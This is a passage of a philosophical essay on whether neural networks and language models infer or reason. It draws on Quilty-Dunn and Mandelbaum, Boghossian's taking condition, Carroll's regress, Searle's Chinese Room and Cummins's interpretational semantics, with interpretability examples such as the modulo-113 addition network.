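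An inference can be fast and unconscious and still differ from an association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then p for a twentieth of a second, masked so that they did not notice it. This made q easier for them to process, but flashing q instead did not make p easier to process. A simple association between p and q should have worked in both directions, although Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out in *How LLMs Might Think* that some associations are stronger in one direction. For example, "mango" brings "fruit" to mind more than "fruit" does "mango".

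Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. The step from a state A to a state B is one if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they are made of parts in a definite way, as sentences are.
2. A rule is built into the system's architecture, and A fits the "if" side of the rule and B the "then" side because of how their parts are arranged.
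3. No intervening factor is responsible for the step.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" is discursive because it divides into words, and dividing it anywhere else ("Bana", "nas a") leaves nonsense. A picture of a banana has no correct division, since any piece of it still shows part of the banana.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a step in thought as an inference only if its rule depends on how the parts of the thought are arranged, not on what the thought is about. Someone who thinks "Bertha is a brown cow" will normally also think "Bertha is a cow", following a rule that takes any thought of the form "X is an AN" to "X is an N". The same rule works for red cars. A system built to go straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" also follows a rule, and if no amount of retraining by exposure can undo the step, it isn't an association either. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum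 don't count the step as an inference, because its rule is specific to rain and streets. They also hold that the early stages of vision are rule-governed but not inferential.

The condition about intervening factors excludes accidents. If a blow to the head makes someone go from two premises to the thought that Bob Dylan is Jesus, the blow is responsible for the step, and no rule of inference covers that step.

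### What "built in" means

A rule is built into a system if, whenever a state fits the rule's "if" side, the system goes on to produce a state that fits its "then" side, other things being equal. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish this from a disposition, a mere tendency to make certain steps. Whether a system has a built-in rule depends on how it would behave without performance errors, which occur when another system interrupts it or something breaks down at a lower level, such as the nerve cells. A mind with many such errors might follow its built-in rule only a small percentage of the time. Another mind might reliably make the same steps without having the rule, perhaps because years of drill had given it the matching associations.

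This distinction matters when an extracted rule's fidelity is below 100%, because someone can always blame the misses on performance errors. The single unit described earlier departed from the counting rule on one input, although nothing interrupted it. The same uneven weights produced its hits and its miss, so it has the longer, exact rule built in, and the counting rule only describes most of its behavior. A network's arithmetic seldom fails, so most of an extracted rule's misses are probably evidence against the rule.

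A language model is a harder case because it has many parts that can interfere with one another. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a full memory can stop a built-in rule from operating, but a belief or a desire can't. A model's other knowledge can override the syllogism circuit mentioned earlier. If that knowledge amounts to beliefs, the syllogism rule is not built into the model as a whole, since beliefs can block it. If the knowledge belongs to a separate system that interferes with the circuit, the rule can still be built in, and the wrong answers are performance errors. Locating the circuit is not enough to establish which description is correct. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether a built-in rule belongs to the thinker or to a part of the thinker.

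A bad rule can meet the conditions. Gottlieb and colleagues use the example of affirming the consequent, which means inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B". For instance, someone might reason that if it rained, the street is wet, and that since the street is wet, it rained. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, as when a sprinkler wet the street. But the rule applies to any subject, and it applies because of how the premises are put together, so a system with this rule built in would be inferring, though badly. Similarly, a math teacher can mark a student's inference as wrong without denying that the student made an inference.

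There is probably a limit to how bad the rules can get. Haugeland argues that we can interpret a system's tokens only if its outputs mostly make sense under the interpretation. If nearly everything a system produced came out false, we would have no grounds for saying one of its tokens meant "if". One fallacy among many sound rules does not remove those grounds.

### Applying the conditions to extracted rules

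Suppose researchers extract the rule "if it is raining, the streets are wet" from a network. At least two mechanisms would fit that rule. The network might have a direct route from its state for rain to its state for wet streets. Or it might have a separate state that represents the conditional, and a general procedure that combines any conditional with its first half to derive the second.

A direct route can easily satisfy the condition about intervening factors. If copying the rain state from one run into another reliably produces the wet-street state, and deleting everything else makes no difference, then nothing else is responsible. Whether the two states are discursive would have to be investigated, and a single undivided pattern of activation for "it is raining" would not qualify. Even if they are, the direct route fails because its rule is specifically about rain and streets, however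 firmly training has built it in. The rule that Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2, which promotes "English" after "speaks" if a Canadian city has appeared, fails for the same reason.

The other mechanism could meet all three conditions. Establishing this would take more than finding structured states because, as Gottlieb and colleagues note, a system could have sentence-like states and still move between them by association, without their structure affecting the transitions. A better test is to give the network a conditional it has never encountered, such as "if the flag is blue, the shop is shut", along with "the flag is blue". A general procedure will produce "the shop is shut" at once, whereas a collection of direct routes has no route for it. Researchers could also swap the state that represents the conditional, leave the state for rain alone, and see whether the conclusion changes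 to match.

A network with a thousand direct routes from premise to conclusion and a network with a thousand stored conditionals plus modus ponens could give identical answers to every question in a test, but they would respond differently to new information. If someone builds a roof over the streets, the second network only needs to drop the conditional "if it rains, the streets get wet" to stop drawing that conclusion, while the first has to be retrained.

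The network that adds modulo 113 does worse on this view than one might expect, given how well it is understood. The removal tests show that it does satisfy the condition about intervening factors. It also has a rule built in, because its weights determine what it does with every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in its training data.

The network fails the condition about discursive states, at least where it does the addition, so its built-in rule is of the wrong kind. Its internal states are points on five circles. Each point has two coordinates, but a different pair of axes would describe it equally well, so it has no correct division into parts. The five circles are separate from one another, but they don't act like the words of a sentence either. Since 113 is prime, every number has its own position on each circle, so each circle represents the number in full. The input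 does have a little structure, with one place for each number, but the network adds by turning one angle through another, which depends on the sizes of the angles and not on any arrangement of parts.

The network from which Michaud and colleagues extracted binary addition comes closer to following the right kind of rule. It adds binary numerals one digit at a time and carries, so its procedure depends on how the numerals are put together. But its rule is still about numbers, and whether that disqualifies it depends partly on an old dispute over whether arithmetic is a branch of logic, as Frege, Whitehead and Russell tried to show.

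### The pocket calculator

The standard objection to this view is the pocket calculator, which follows built-in rules although hardly anyone thinks it reasons. The objection is very strong against the simple view that reasoning is truth-preserving symbol manipulation. Haugeland says computers are useful for calculation because the meaning takes care of itself as long as the machine follows the formal rules.

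Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reply that a calculator's rules are arithmetical, not logical. But the same objection can be made using a device that follows a logical rule. Suppose a pocket device takes sentences instead of numbers. When someone types in "P" and "if P then Q", it displays "Q", whatever sentences P and Q are. Its states have parts in a definite order, its rule is modus ponens, and nothing intervenes. Yet it seems no more of a reasoner than the calculator.

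One response is to require that the rule be usable on any subject matter. That excludes the network that adds modulo 113 and every circuit with a single narrow job. It hardly excludes the calculator, since people can add up anything from sheep to insurance premiums, and it does not exclude the logic device at all. The requirement excludes more if it applies to the whole system instead of the rule. Newell and Simon require a symbol system to have expressions for every process it can carry out, and to be able to create any expression and modify it in any way. Neither a pocket calculator nor the logic device can do this. But an ordinary laptop more or less can, because, as Newell and Simon remark, the system they define closely resembles a general-purpose computer. Anyone who denies that a calculator reasons will probably also deny that a laptop running a spreadsheet does. Newell and Simon claimed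 only that a large enough symbol system could be organized to be intelligent.

Another response is that the rule must belong to a system with beliefs. This is the natural response for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, whose definition is meant for steps between thoughts, and it deals with both devices. If someone enters "the shop is shut" and then "the shop is open", the logic device does nothing about the conflict. Haugeland lists what else we would expect of a system before taking its tokens as beliefs or reports. Obvious consequences should be easy to get out of it, and it should tend to remove contradictions. Its reports should also match its surroundings. If it produces a token whenever a rabbit runs past, that token can't sensibly mean that there is a flaming giraffe.

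However, some of these expectations already involve reasoning. If having beliefs consists partly in drawing conclusions from them, we can't establish that a system has beliefs before asking whether it reasons. We would have to establish both together, from the behavior of the whole system. This circularity isn't fatal, since many concepts depend on each other in this way, but it considerably weakens the original view. Following the right kind of rule would then be only one part of reasoning, and an extracted rule, however general, could never show by itself that a network reasons.

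The remaining option is to accept that the calculator does reason, in a minimal way. People may be reluctant to say so because a calculator can do so little, not because of anything about its individual steps. A scientific category can also include surprising members. But on this view, a network's ability to reason is unremarkable, because the adding network reasons just as much as a calculator does, and the interesting question is what people do beyond that. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not go this far, though they grant that their conditions may fall short of a richer notion of reasoning as something a person does.

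The reply about beliefs is the most convincing of these, because it explains why the logic device seems empty even though its rule is faultless. Many philosophers think this reply still omits something. Kuczynski's objector says that a person who infers Q recognizes that the premises support it, and that putting symbols in the right order does not amount to recognizing this. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, likewise holds that a person making an inference typically has some appreciation that the conclusion follows, though he thinks a feeling can provide this without a second belief.

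## The view that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?* (2012), Paul Boghossian argues that reasoning must meet a "taking condition": the reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The logic device described above applies modus ponens without error, but nothing in it amounts to a view about whether its inputs support its output.

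### Why causing a belief is not enough

Boghossian's main example is someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The first two beliefs cause the third, but a belief can cause another without the person inferring the second from the first. In an example Boghossian takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that it is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer the stain from her presence.

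Boghossian adds a case in which one thought directly causes another, to show that the problem isn't the roundabout route. A depressive can't think about how much fun he is having without at once thinking about how much suffering there is in the world. He does not regard his own fun as a reason to believe that others suffer, and Boghossian thinks this is why he hasn't inferred it. The idea comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as judging something because we know of other truths that justify it. Boghossian relaxes this description to allow for bad inferences and inferences from false premises.

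The condition also explains how two people can take the same premises differently. The possibility that the conclusion is false even though the premises are true should worry a mathematician, who took the premises to guarantee the conclusion, but need not worry a scientist, who took them only to make it likely. Boghossian also considers someone who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the Peano axioms, the usual starting assumptions about whole numbers, without the long proof in between. He says that the theorem does follow, but that an ordinary person can't make this inference because they can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

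In his later papers, Boghossian gives most weight to the fact that people blame each other for reasoning badly. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) remarks that digestion can go badly too, but nobody holds a person responsible for that, because she doesn't control it. He concludes that inferring must be something people do, with the aim of working out what they have reason to believe. He thinks this immediately excludes machines, since we hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its reasoning, not the machine.

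In Boghossian's argument, blame is evidence that human reasoners sometimes take their premises to support their conclusions. The absence of blame is much weaker evidence that machines never do. Even if a machine did take its premises to support its conclusions, people might still blame only its designers, perhaps because they saw no point in blaming a machine.

### Broome on rules that seem right

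In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) agrees that people who reason about what to believe meet the taking condition, but he derives this from an account of rules. He holds that reasoning is following a rule, and that following a rule is acting on a disposition both to act in a certain way and to have acting that way seem right. Most people asked for 68 + 57 will answer 125, and the answer will seem right to them in a way it wouldn't if they had been asked to pick a number at random and said 125.

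According to Broome, seeming right essentially involves being open to correction and is not a feeling. Someone who says that nine sixes are 54 recognizes that this might stop seeming right if she checked it, for instance by taking 6 from 60. Someone who picks a number at random has nothing to check. Following a rule also doesn't require thinking that one ought to follow it. A man who avoids stepping on the lines in the sidewalk is following a rule, and stepping on one seems wrong to him, even if he scolds himself for playing such a childish game.

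Broome argues that someone implicitly takes the premises to support a conclusion if she is disposed to believe the conclusion when she believes the premises, and this seems right to her. She need not consciously believe that they support it. This makes it easier to investigate whether a machine takes premises to support a conclusion, because researchers can test dispositions.

Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, objects that inferring takes more than a step's seeming right. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured them can still see them as unequal while believing they are equal, without being irrational. But something has gone badly wrong with a person who says, "It rained, therefore the streets are wet, but that's a bad inference." If inferring were only acting on a disposition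 in a way that seems right, this person would be no more at fault than the one looking at the lines. Hlobil thinks a theory of inference should start from this clash between drawing a conclusion and judging the step to be bad.

### What a person does and what a part of her does

Illusions also show that many processes happen in a person without her carrying them out. The image on the retina does not determine what she is looking at, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. Her visual system arrives at one interpretation through steps that resemble inference, which Hermann von Helmholtz called unconscious inferences in the nineteenth century. But we don't say that she inferred the size of the object. She just sees it, and she can't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal by reminding herself that they are.

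Philosophers call what a whole person does "personal" and what goes on in her parts "sub-personal". Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, doesn't mind if psychologists use the word "inference" for both, but he worries that the shared word can hide a difference between them. A viewer isn't responsible for how her visual system is wired, and its mistakes don't make her irrational, although once she knows about an illusion, she is responsible for not being fooled by it.

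Gottlieb and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. People can see only because something in them makes inference-like steps, but it does not follow that people infer when they see. Likewise, a model's ability may depend on inference somewhere inside it even though the model itself infers nothing. On this view, the syllogism circuit mentioned earlier is like early vision. Swaps could prove that the circuit goes from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "all A are C" on every subject, but this would still describe only a part of the model. The model's other knowledge can also override the circuit, much as a viewer who has measured two lines can disregard how long they look.

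It is less clear what corresponds to the person. It could be the trained network or one running copy of it in one conversation, and Gottlieb and colleagues leave this open. The network that adds modulo 113 is little more than its circuit, so there is nothing else in it that could take the premises to support the conclusion.

### Carroll's regress

The taking condition sounds like a demand for one more belief, the belief that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's story about the tortoise, which Harman used to show that a rule is not a process, also shows why an extra belief won't do. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), starts with a step from Euclid:

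- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B, and Achilles gets it to accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Because C is now a premise too, the tortoise needs D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It then needs E, which says the same of A, B, C and D. Months later they have reached step 1,001, and the tortoise expects several million more.

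Achilles introduced each new claim to get the tortoise from the premises to Z, but each claim only became another premise. The belief that A and B support Z is roughly the same as C. If that belief serves as a premise, the thinker needs a further belief to connect the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end.

Boghossian considers whether the belief that the premises support the conclusion could be a background belief rather than a premise, and finds this circular. A conclusion is based on its premises but not on background beliefs, and a theory of inference has to explain what being based on a premise is. Children also pose a problem for the view. In Boghossian's example, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and decides to look behind the hedge.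 Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may not have the concept of one proposition following from another.

In 2012 Boghossian proposed that taking the premises to support the conclusion consists in following a rule, such as modus ponens, rather than in having a belief about the rule. But following a rule also seems to need an inference: the rule requires a certain act in certain cases, this is such a case, so I will do it. To stop the regress, Boghossian suggested treating rule-following as "an unanalyzable primitive", which nobody can explain in other terms. The only alternative he saw was to give up the ordinary idea of a person reasoning.

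If nothing simpler makes up rule-following, it is hard to see what researchers could find in a network or a brain that would show whether it follows a rule in this sense. Hlobil adds that treating rule-following as primitive leaves a puzzle like the one about bad inferences. It is just as irrational to follow a rule while judging that one is following it incorrectly, and a primitive notion of rule-following can't explain why.

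By 2018 Boghossian was more hopeful, and he split the regress into two problems. The first is how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. He answers that she does so by intuition. It strikes her, without her having to infer it, that whenever premises of this form are true, so is the conclusion. The second problem is how the taking then leads her to the conclusion without a further inference. He compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When the ball comes to her left, the player hits a backhand without reasoning from her intention. In quick everyday inferences, he says, the taking is tacit, like a practiced user's grasp of how to unlock a phone.

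The tennis player example is a good reply to the tortoise, who was not disposed to act on what it accepted. But the reply assumes that a general state can guide what someone does without their also judging that the guidance is correct. If that is possible, it is fair to ask why an inference needs such a judgement.

### Reasoning without taking

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that any workable theory must admit some steps in thought that are in good order although the thinker doesn't take them to be. He sees no good reason to deny that some of these steps are inferences. He proposes that someone infers a conclusion when she accepts the premises and comes to accept the conclusion for the reason that she accepts the premises.

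Wright compares inference to ordinary action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and walks to the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain why she goes, even if she never thinks of them as good reasons for going. A child or a smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. The woman also doesn't have to follow a rule telling her to act on her beliefs and desires. If she regularly failed to act on them, we would have no grounds for saying that she had them. Wright thinks the basic rules of inference are similar, in that conforming to them is part of having beliefs at all.

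Wright acknowledges gaps in his proposal. Some people regularly deny the antecedent. They reason, for instance, that if it rained the streets are wet, and it didn't rain, so the streets are dry. This mistake can't be part of what it is to have beliefs, so something else must make it an inference. Wright also has no account of what it is to do something for one reason and not another. Without one, his proposal is as hard to test on a machine as the taking condition, because it depends on "for the reason that" just as the taking condition depends on "taking".

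Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues against the condition with examples of people who don't know what they are responding to. In one, you are in line at the post office, listening to the clerk deal with another customer, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You couldn't say why, but you are responding to her tone of voice, her face and the way she handles the packages. In another, you usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you decide after one that it is yucky. Without realizing it, you are responding to the salt and the grease, to moral arguments against eating meat, and to the fact that someone you dislike loves pepperoni. If these factors went away, your conclusion would weaken.

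Siegel counts both cases as inferences because the conclusions are only as good as their grounds. An enemy's liking for pepperoni is a poor reason to dislike it, and this makes the conclusion worse. A defender of the taking requirement might say that you do at least take something about the clerk to show that she is kind. Siegel replies that the clerk's particular features, rather than this vague thought, led you to the conclusion, and that they produced the vague thought as well. The defender could instead suppose that you take those particular features to show kindness, but in a way that you can't detect. Siegel finds it hard to say what this would add to the fact that you responded to them.

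Mark Richard describes a similar case, in which a man suddenly realizes that two acquaintances are sleeping together but can't say what gave it away. Boghossian replies that the man has an intuition caused by his past experiences and need not have inferred anything. This reply saves the condition, but not very convincingly. If the forgotten evidence was only a spiteful rumor, we would criticize the man's belief for resting on it, just as we would criticize a conclusion drawn from bad evidence.

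If Siegel is right, a network's inability to report which features it relied on doesn't count against its being a reasoner, since people often can't report this either. But her examples don't show that every circuit reasons, because she is concerned with responses that reflect well or badly on the subject's rationality, and she sets the early stages of vision aside.

Hilary Kornblith, whom Boghossian quotes at length, argues from the behavior of animals. A frog will suck up a metal pellet rolled past it as if it were a fly, and will do the same with each new pellet. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but it stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith concludes that the plover reasons, because its representations interact on the basis of what they represent. He does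 not require the bird to have any view about its own steps. Infants who can't yet speak raise the same difficulty for the taking condition.

Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also interact on the basis of their content, although he infers nothing. This refutes Kornblith's definition as it stands, but the plover changes its behavior when the evidence changes, whereas nothing suggests that the depressive would stop thinking of suffering if he learned that there was less of it. Boghossian points out that children use the word "so" early and that adults tell them not to jump to conclusions. He guesses that children grasp the idea of one thing supporting another at about three or four, though he says he doesn't know the research. He excludes animals because he doubts that they could have done otherwise.

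Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "inference". Boghossian grants that transitions sensitive to content, with the right role in the system, may account for what we are tempted to call inference in animals, visual systems and machines. He reserves his own notion for steps that a person can be held responsible for. The rest of the dispute is about whether people tacitly take their premises to support their conclusions even when they reach them quickly and without reflection. The only evidence that they do is that it would explain other things, such as why we say "so". Siegel's examples make it doubtful that all human inference involves such a taking.

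### What could do the taking in a machine

On Boghossian's view, carrying out an extracted rule is not enough for a network to count as reasoning. He imagines a creature wired to go straight from the Peano axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem. The creature never gets this step wrong, but it infers nothing, because wiring can connect any two states whether or not the creature takes the first to support the second. If researchers extracted this rule with 100% fidelity from a network, and every swap came out as predicted, they would have shown only that the network is wired this way.

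Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that bare inferential transitions, which are steps between structured thoughts that follow a built-in rule, already amount to implicit taking. Only explicit taking also requires a disposition to endorse the step. This view avoids the regress, but the taking condition then adds almost nothing. The logic device would meet it too, unless we denied that its states are thoughts, and we would then be excluding the device on that ground, not because of the taking condition.

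A more ambitious suggestion is a second internal state that rates the step. Suppose this state is high when the premises support the conclusion and low when they don't, and the network passes the conclusion on only if the rating is high. Researchers could intervene on the rating to test whether the network draws the conclusion because of it, as the taking condition requires. If they force the rating down during a good step, the network should withhold the conclusion, and if they force it up during a bad step, the network should pass the conclusion on.

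Wright aims his version of the regress at states like this. The rating might be general, for example that all steps of a certain form are good. The system then has to recognize that the present step has this form and is therefore good, which looks like another inference. Or the rating might be about this step only. But a reasoner can make unlimited new inferences, so the system needs a general way to rate each one correctly, and this too looks like inference. If every inference needs a rating, these further inferences need ratings of their own. Moving the process to a sub-personal level doesn't help, because parts of a system can't finish an endless series any more than people can.

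In an actual network, the series would not start, because the rating would be one more set of activations. The weights would compute it from the premises, it would affect the output through other weights, and neither step would need a further rating to approve it. So the regress leaves a rating possible but shows that some steps must work without one, which means a rating can't be what makes every step an inference. Boghossian's later position allows for this, since a rating that arises and acts without inference resembles his intuition and his tennis player quite closely.

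A simple example suggests that a rating isn't enough. A calculator could apply Leibniz's check, casting out nines, to every product before displaying it, and start again if the check failed. It would display its answer partly because the answer passed the check, and it would also pass the intervention test. But hardly anyone would be more inclined to say that this calculator reasons than that an ordinary one does.

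The calculator's check can only release a number or hold it back, whereas a person who thinks a step is bad can also doubt her other conclusions of the same kind, look for a better argument, or give up a premise. In a passage that Boghossian quotes, Philip Pettit says that simple robots can't reason because they can't ask whether one proposition follows from another and let the answer guide what they believe. Language models can at least write such questions down, though what they write about their own steps may not match what happens inside them.

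This suggests better tests than looking for a rating. A model that takes its premises to guarantee a conclusion should withdraw the conclusion when someone describes a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, but a model that takes them only to make the conclusion likely need not. Researchers could look for an internal state that differs between these two ways of taking the premises, swap it, and see whether the model's response to the counterexample changes. Hlobil's clash provides another test. If a model judges a step to be bad but draws the conclusion regardless, the step resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even after the viewer has measured the lines. If the judgement regularly leads the model to drop the conclusion or defend the step, the model at least begins to meet the taking condition.

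Even then, the rating has to be about the step. A number that rises whenever a step is valid may represent that validity or only correlate with it, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer correlates with temperature.

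## The view that the symbols must mean something to the system

Some philosophers think the numbers in a computer mean something only to the people who use it, just as a thermometer's reading means something only to the person who looks at it. If they are right, the network that adds modulo 113 may not even calculate in its own right, because its states would stand for numbers only to its users. It would also have no premises that could support a conclusion.

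### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. If a man in a story got a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story left this out.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols by shape alone and tell him which ones to hand back in response to which others. The people outside call one batch the story, another the questions, and the symbols he hands back the answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he still has no idea that they are about a hamburger. The argument has three premises:

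1. The man in the room carries out the program.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that he lacks.

Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his wording of the third premise: "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". He writes that his adding machine also understands nothing, and that people say it "knows how" to add only because they extend their own purposes to their tools.

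According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks. Suppose a clerk memorizes and runs a chess program that writes its moves in a number code. He may be winning a game without knowing that he is playing chess. So a description can be true of the process a person carries out even if that person couldn't give it. Searle may be right that playing chess in this sense requires no understanding, but the man's ignorance still doesn't prove that nothing in the situation understands Chinese.

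Other critics would put the computer in a robot, so that cameras and motors connect its symbols to things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives Searle's reply that he could sit inside the robot, receiving some symbols from a camera and sending others to the motors, and still understand only the rules. He adds that these critics have conceded that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. If meaning depends on connections to the world, researchers can't establish it by extracting a rule, however well the rule fits.

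### Whether a calculator adds

Fred Dretske denied that computers even do arithmetic. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, distinguishes what people do with an instrument from what the instrument does. When someone multiplies with a slide rule, for example, the person does the multiplying. He argues that adding means working with numerical information, and that symbols carry information in the true sense only if they matter to whatever is handling them. A computer handles electrical impulses, which have numerical meanings only because people assigned them, so in his view it does not add.

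Dretske argued in an earlier paper, *Machines and the Mental* (1985), that a system's symbols mean something to it only if at least some of them are actual signs of the things they stand for. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, illustrates this with the belief that dogs are animals. A person's belief is about dogs because the sight and sound of dogs can bring it to mind. A computer can store the sentence "dogs are animals" without any such connection to dogs.

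Hauser thinks this requirement is too strong. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and Helen Keller wrote about many things she had never seen or heard. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody can perceive a number and numbers don't cause anything. The most he could reasonably require is an ability to apply numerals to things, as in counting. A person cut off from all sensation could still count breaths. Hauser concludes that a calculator means numbers by its numerals if it can count key presses or the repetitions of a step in its program.

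In his exchange with Hauser under the same title (2005), William Rapaport, a sympathetic critic, objects that a pocket calculator can't count its key presses. He thinks it does link the numerals on its buttons and display to internal structures that serve as numbers, and that this is enough for thinking in a minimal sense, which requires only one mental ability. The calculator doesn't think in a fuller sense, because it can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers.

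The network that adds modulo 113 fails even Hauser's modest test. It can't count anything, and it has no way to receive three apples as input.

Wittgenstein raised the question in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and produces the answer to 25 × 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He says it is essential to mathematics that people also use its signs "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), for jobs outside mathematics such as counting and measuring. Nobody uses the accidental machine's signs for anything, so the marks it produces are right but are not yet mathematics.

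Wittgenstein also tests the idea on a person. *Wittgenstein on Mathematics and Games* quotes his example of a game in which players multiply 7, 3, 6 and 8 with one another and try to get as close as possible to 7,368 in the fewest steps. He asks whether someone who had learned arithmetic only for such a game would have learned something different from the rest of us. The player would make the same marks on paper, but might not know that they could help split a bill.

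Dretske looks for a connection between the machine and the world, whereas Wittgenstein looks for a use, which other people can supply. On Wittgenstein's view, a shop's calculator therefore counts more plausibly as calculating than the accidental machine does, even if the two are identical inside. The network that adds modulo 113 is more like the player of the game, since researchers trained it for study and nobody needed its sums.

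### Giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) develops the idea that meaning depends on use. On this view, reasoning means taking part in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a flag is red takes on commitments. She has to accept that it is colored, can't also say that it is blue all over, and owes a reason if anyone challenges her. A parrot may squawk "red" at red things just as reliably, but it makes no claim, because for the parrot nothing follows from the squawk.

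*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies Brandom's theory to language models. An important part of that theory is material inference, a step that is good because of what its words mean rather than its logical form. For example, the step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" needs no hidden premise that all apples are fruits. Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models learn such steps directly from text, without anyone programming in the rules of logic. Brandom's view reverses Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's verdict on the direct route from rain to wet streets. For Brandom, such a step can be a good inference even though it works for only one subject, if whoever takes it can be held to it.

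Arai and Tsugawa find the social side of the theory in training with human ratings, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. This is the weaker part of their case, because rewards can also teach a parrot when to squawk without committing it to anything. A model's response to being challenged is better evidence. In conversation, language models give reasons, withdraw claims and adjust what they say next, so they come much closer to Brandom's practice than a parrot does. But a model may withdraw a claim in one conversation and repeat it in the next, which makes it unclear who or what the commitment belonged to.

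### Numbers, hours or notes

The tokens given to the network that adds modulo 113 are arbitrary labels with no built-in connection to quantity. They could equally stand for the hours on a 113-hour clock, where 20 hours after hour 100 it is hour 7, or for steps in a musical scale with 113 notes to the octave, where going up 100 steps and then 20 more leads to note 7 of the next octave. If a composer had drawn up the same table of examples to describe such a scale, and training had started from the same random weights and run the same way, the resulting network would have had identical weights.

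Even if the labels stand for numbers, it isn't settled which ones. Each label could stand for twice the usual number, less 113 where necessary. Then "100" stands for 87, "20" for 40 and "7" for 14, and when the network combines "100" and "20" to get "7", it is still right, because 87 + 40 − 113 = 14. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 works in the same way. The operation could also be multiplication. If the label n stands for the remainder of 4ⁿ after division by 227, then "1", "2" and "3" stand for 4, 16 and 64, and when the network combines "1" and "2" to get "3", it is multiplying 4 by 16. This works for every pair of labels, because 4¹¹³ leaves a remainder of 1.

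Drew McDermott warned against naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he writes that a programmer who does this is "merely begging the question", or assuming what he ought to prove. Researchers do something similar when they label a direction in the network "cos(w(a + b))" and then report that the network adds a and b. Renaming the ten directions G0001 to G0010 would test how much of the claim depends on the labels. Much of it would remain, including the circular arrangement of the states, the way they combine, and the collapse in performance when researchers remove them, but the word "number" would not, because it came from the researchers.

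Robert Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics* (1989), gives a precise account of what makes it true that a machine adds. A machine adds if there is an interpretation of its states under which its workings match addition. For the network, write N(s, t) for the label it produces from the labels s and t, and I(s) for the number that s stands for. The network adds modulo 113 if there is an I such that

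N(s, t) = u exactly when I(s) + I(t) leaves the remainder I(u).

Of the more than 10¹⁸⁴ ways to pair 113 labels with 113 numbers, only 112 satisfy this condition. Users can't make the network add by deciding to see it that way, and they can be mistaken about what its states stand for. Cummins imagines an adding machine with the wrong labels on its buttons. Calling the labels wrong makes sense only if the machine's states have meanings that don't depend on them. This is a good answer to Dretske, who held that people assign all the numerical meanings.

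But if a match is all that matters, the network also tells the time on a 113-hour clock and multiplies modulo 227. Cummins accepts this sort of consequence. He compares representation to mathematical modeling, where the same equation may fit two systems and it would be a misunderstanding to ask which one it "really" represents. He also says that this kind of representation is very different from the kind that makes a thought be about something. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, objects that mappings are easy to find, and that only a more robust relation justifies calling an internal state a representation.

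The network adds in the same sense that an adding machine does, regardless of anyone's opinion, but that doesn't show that the numbers mean anything to the network.

### What else could fix a meaning

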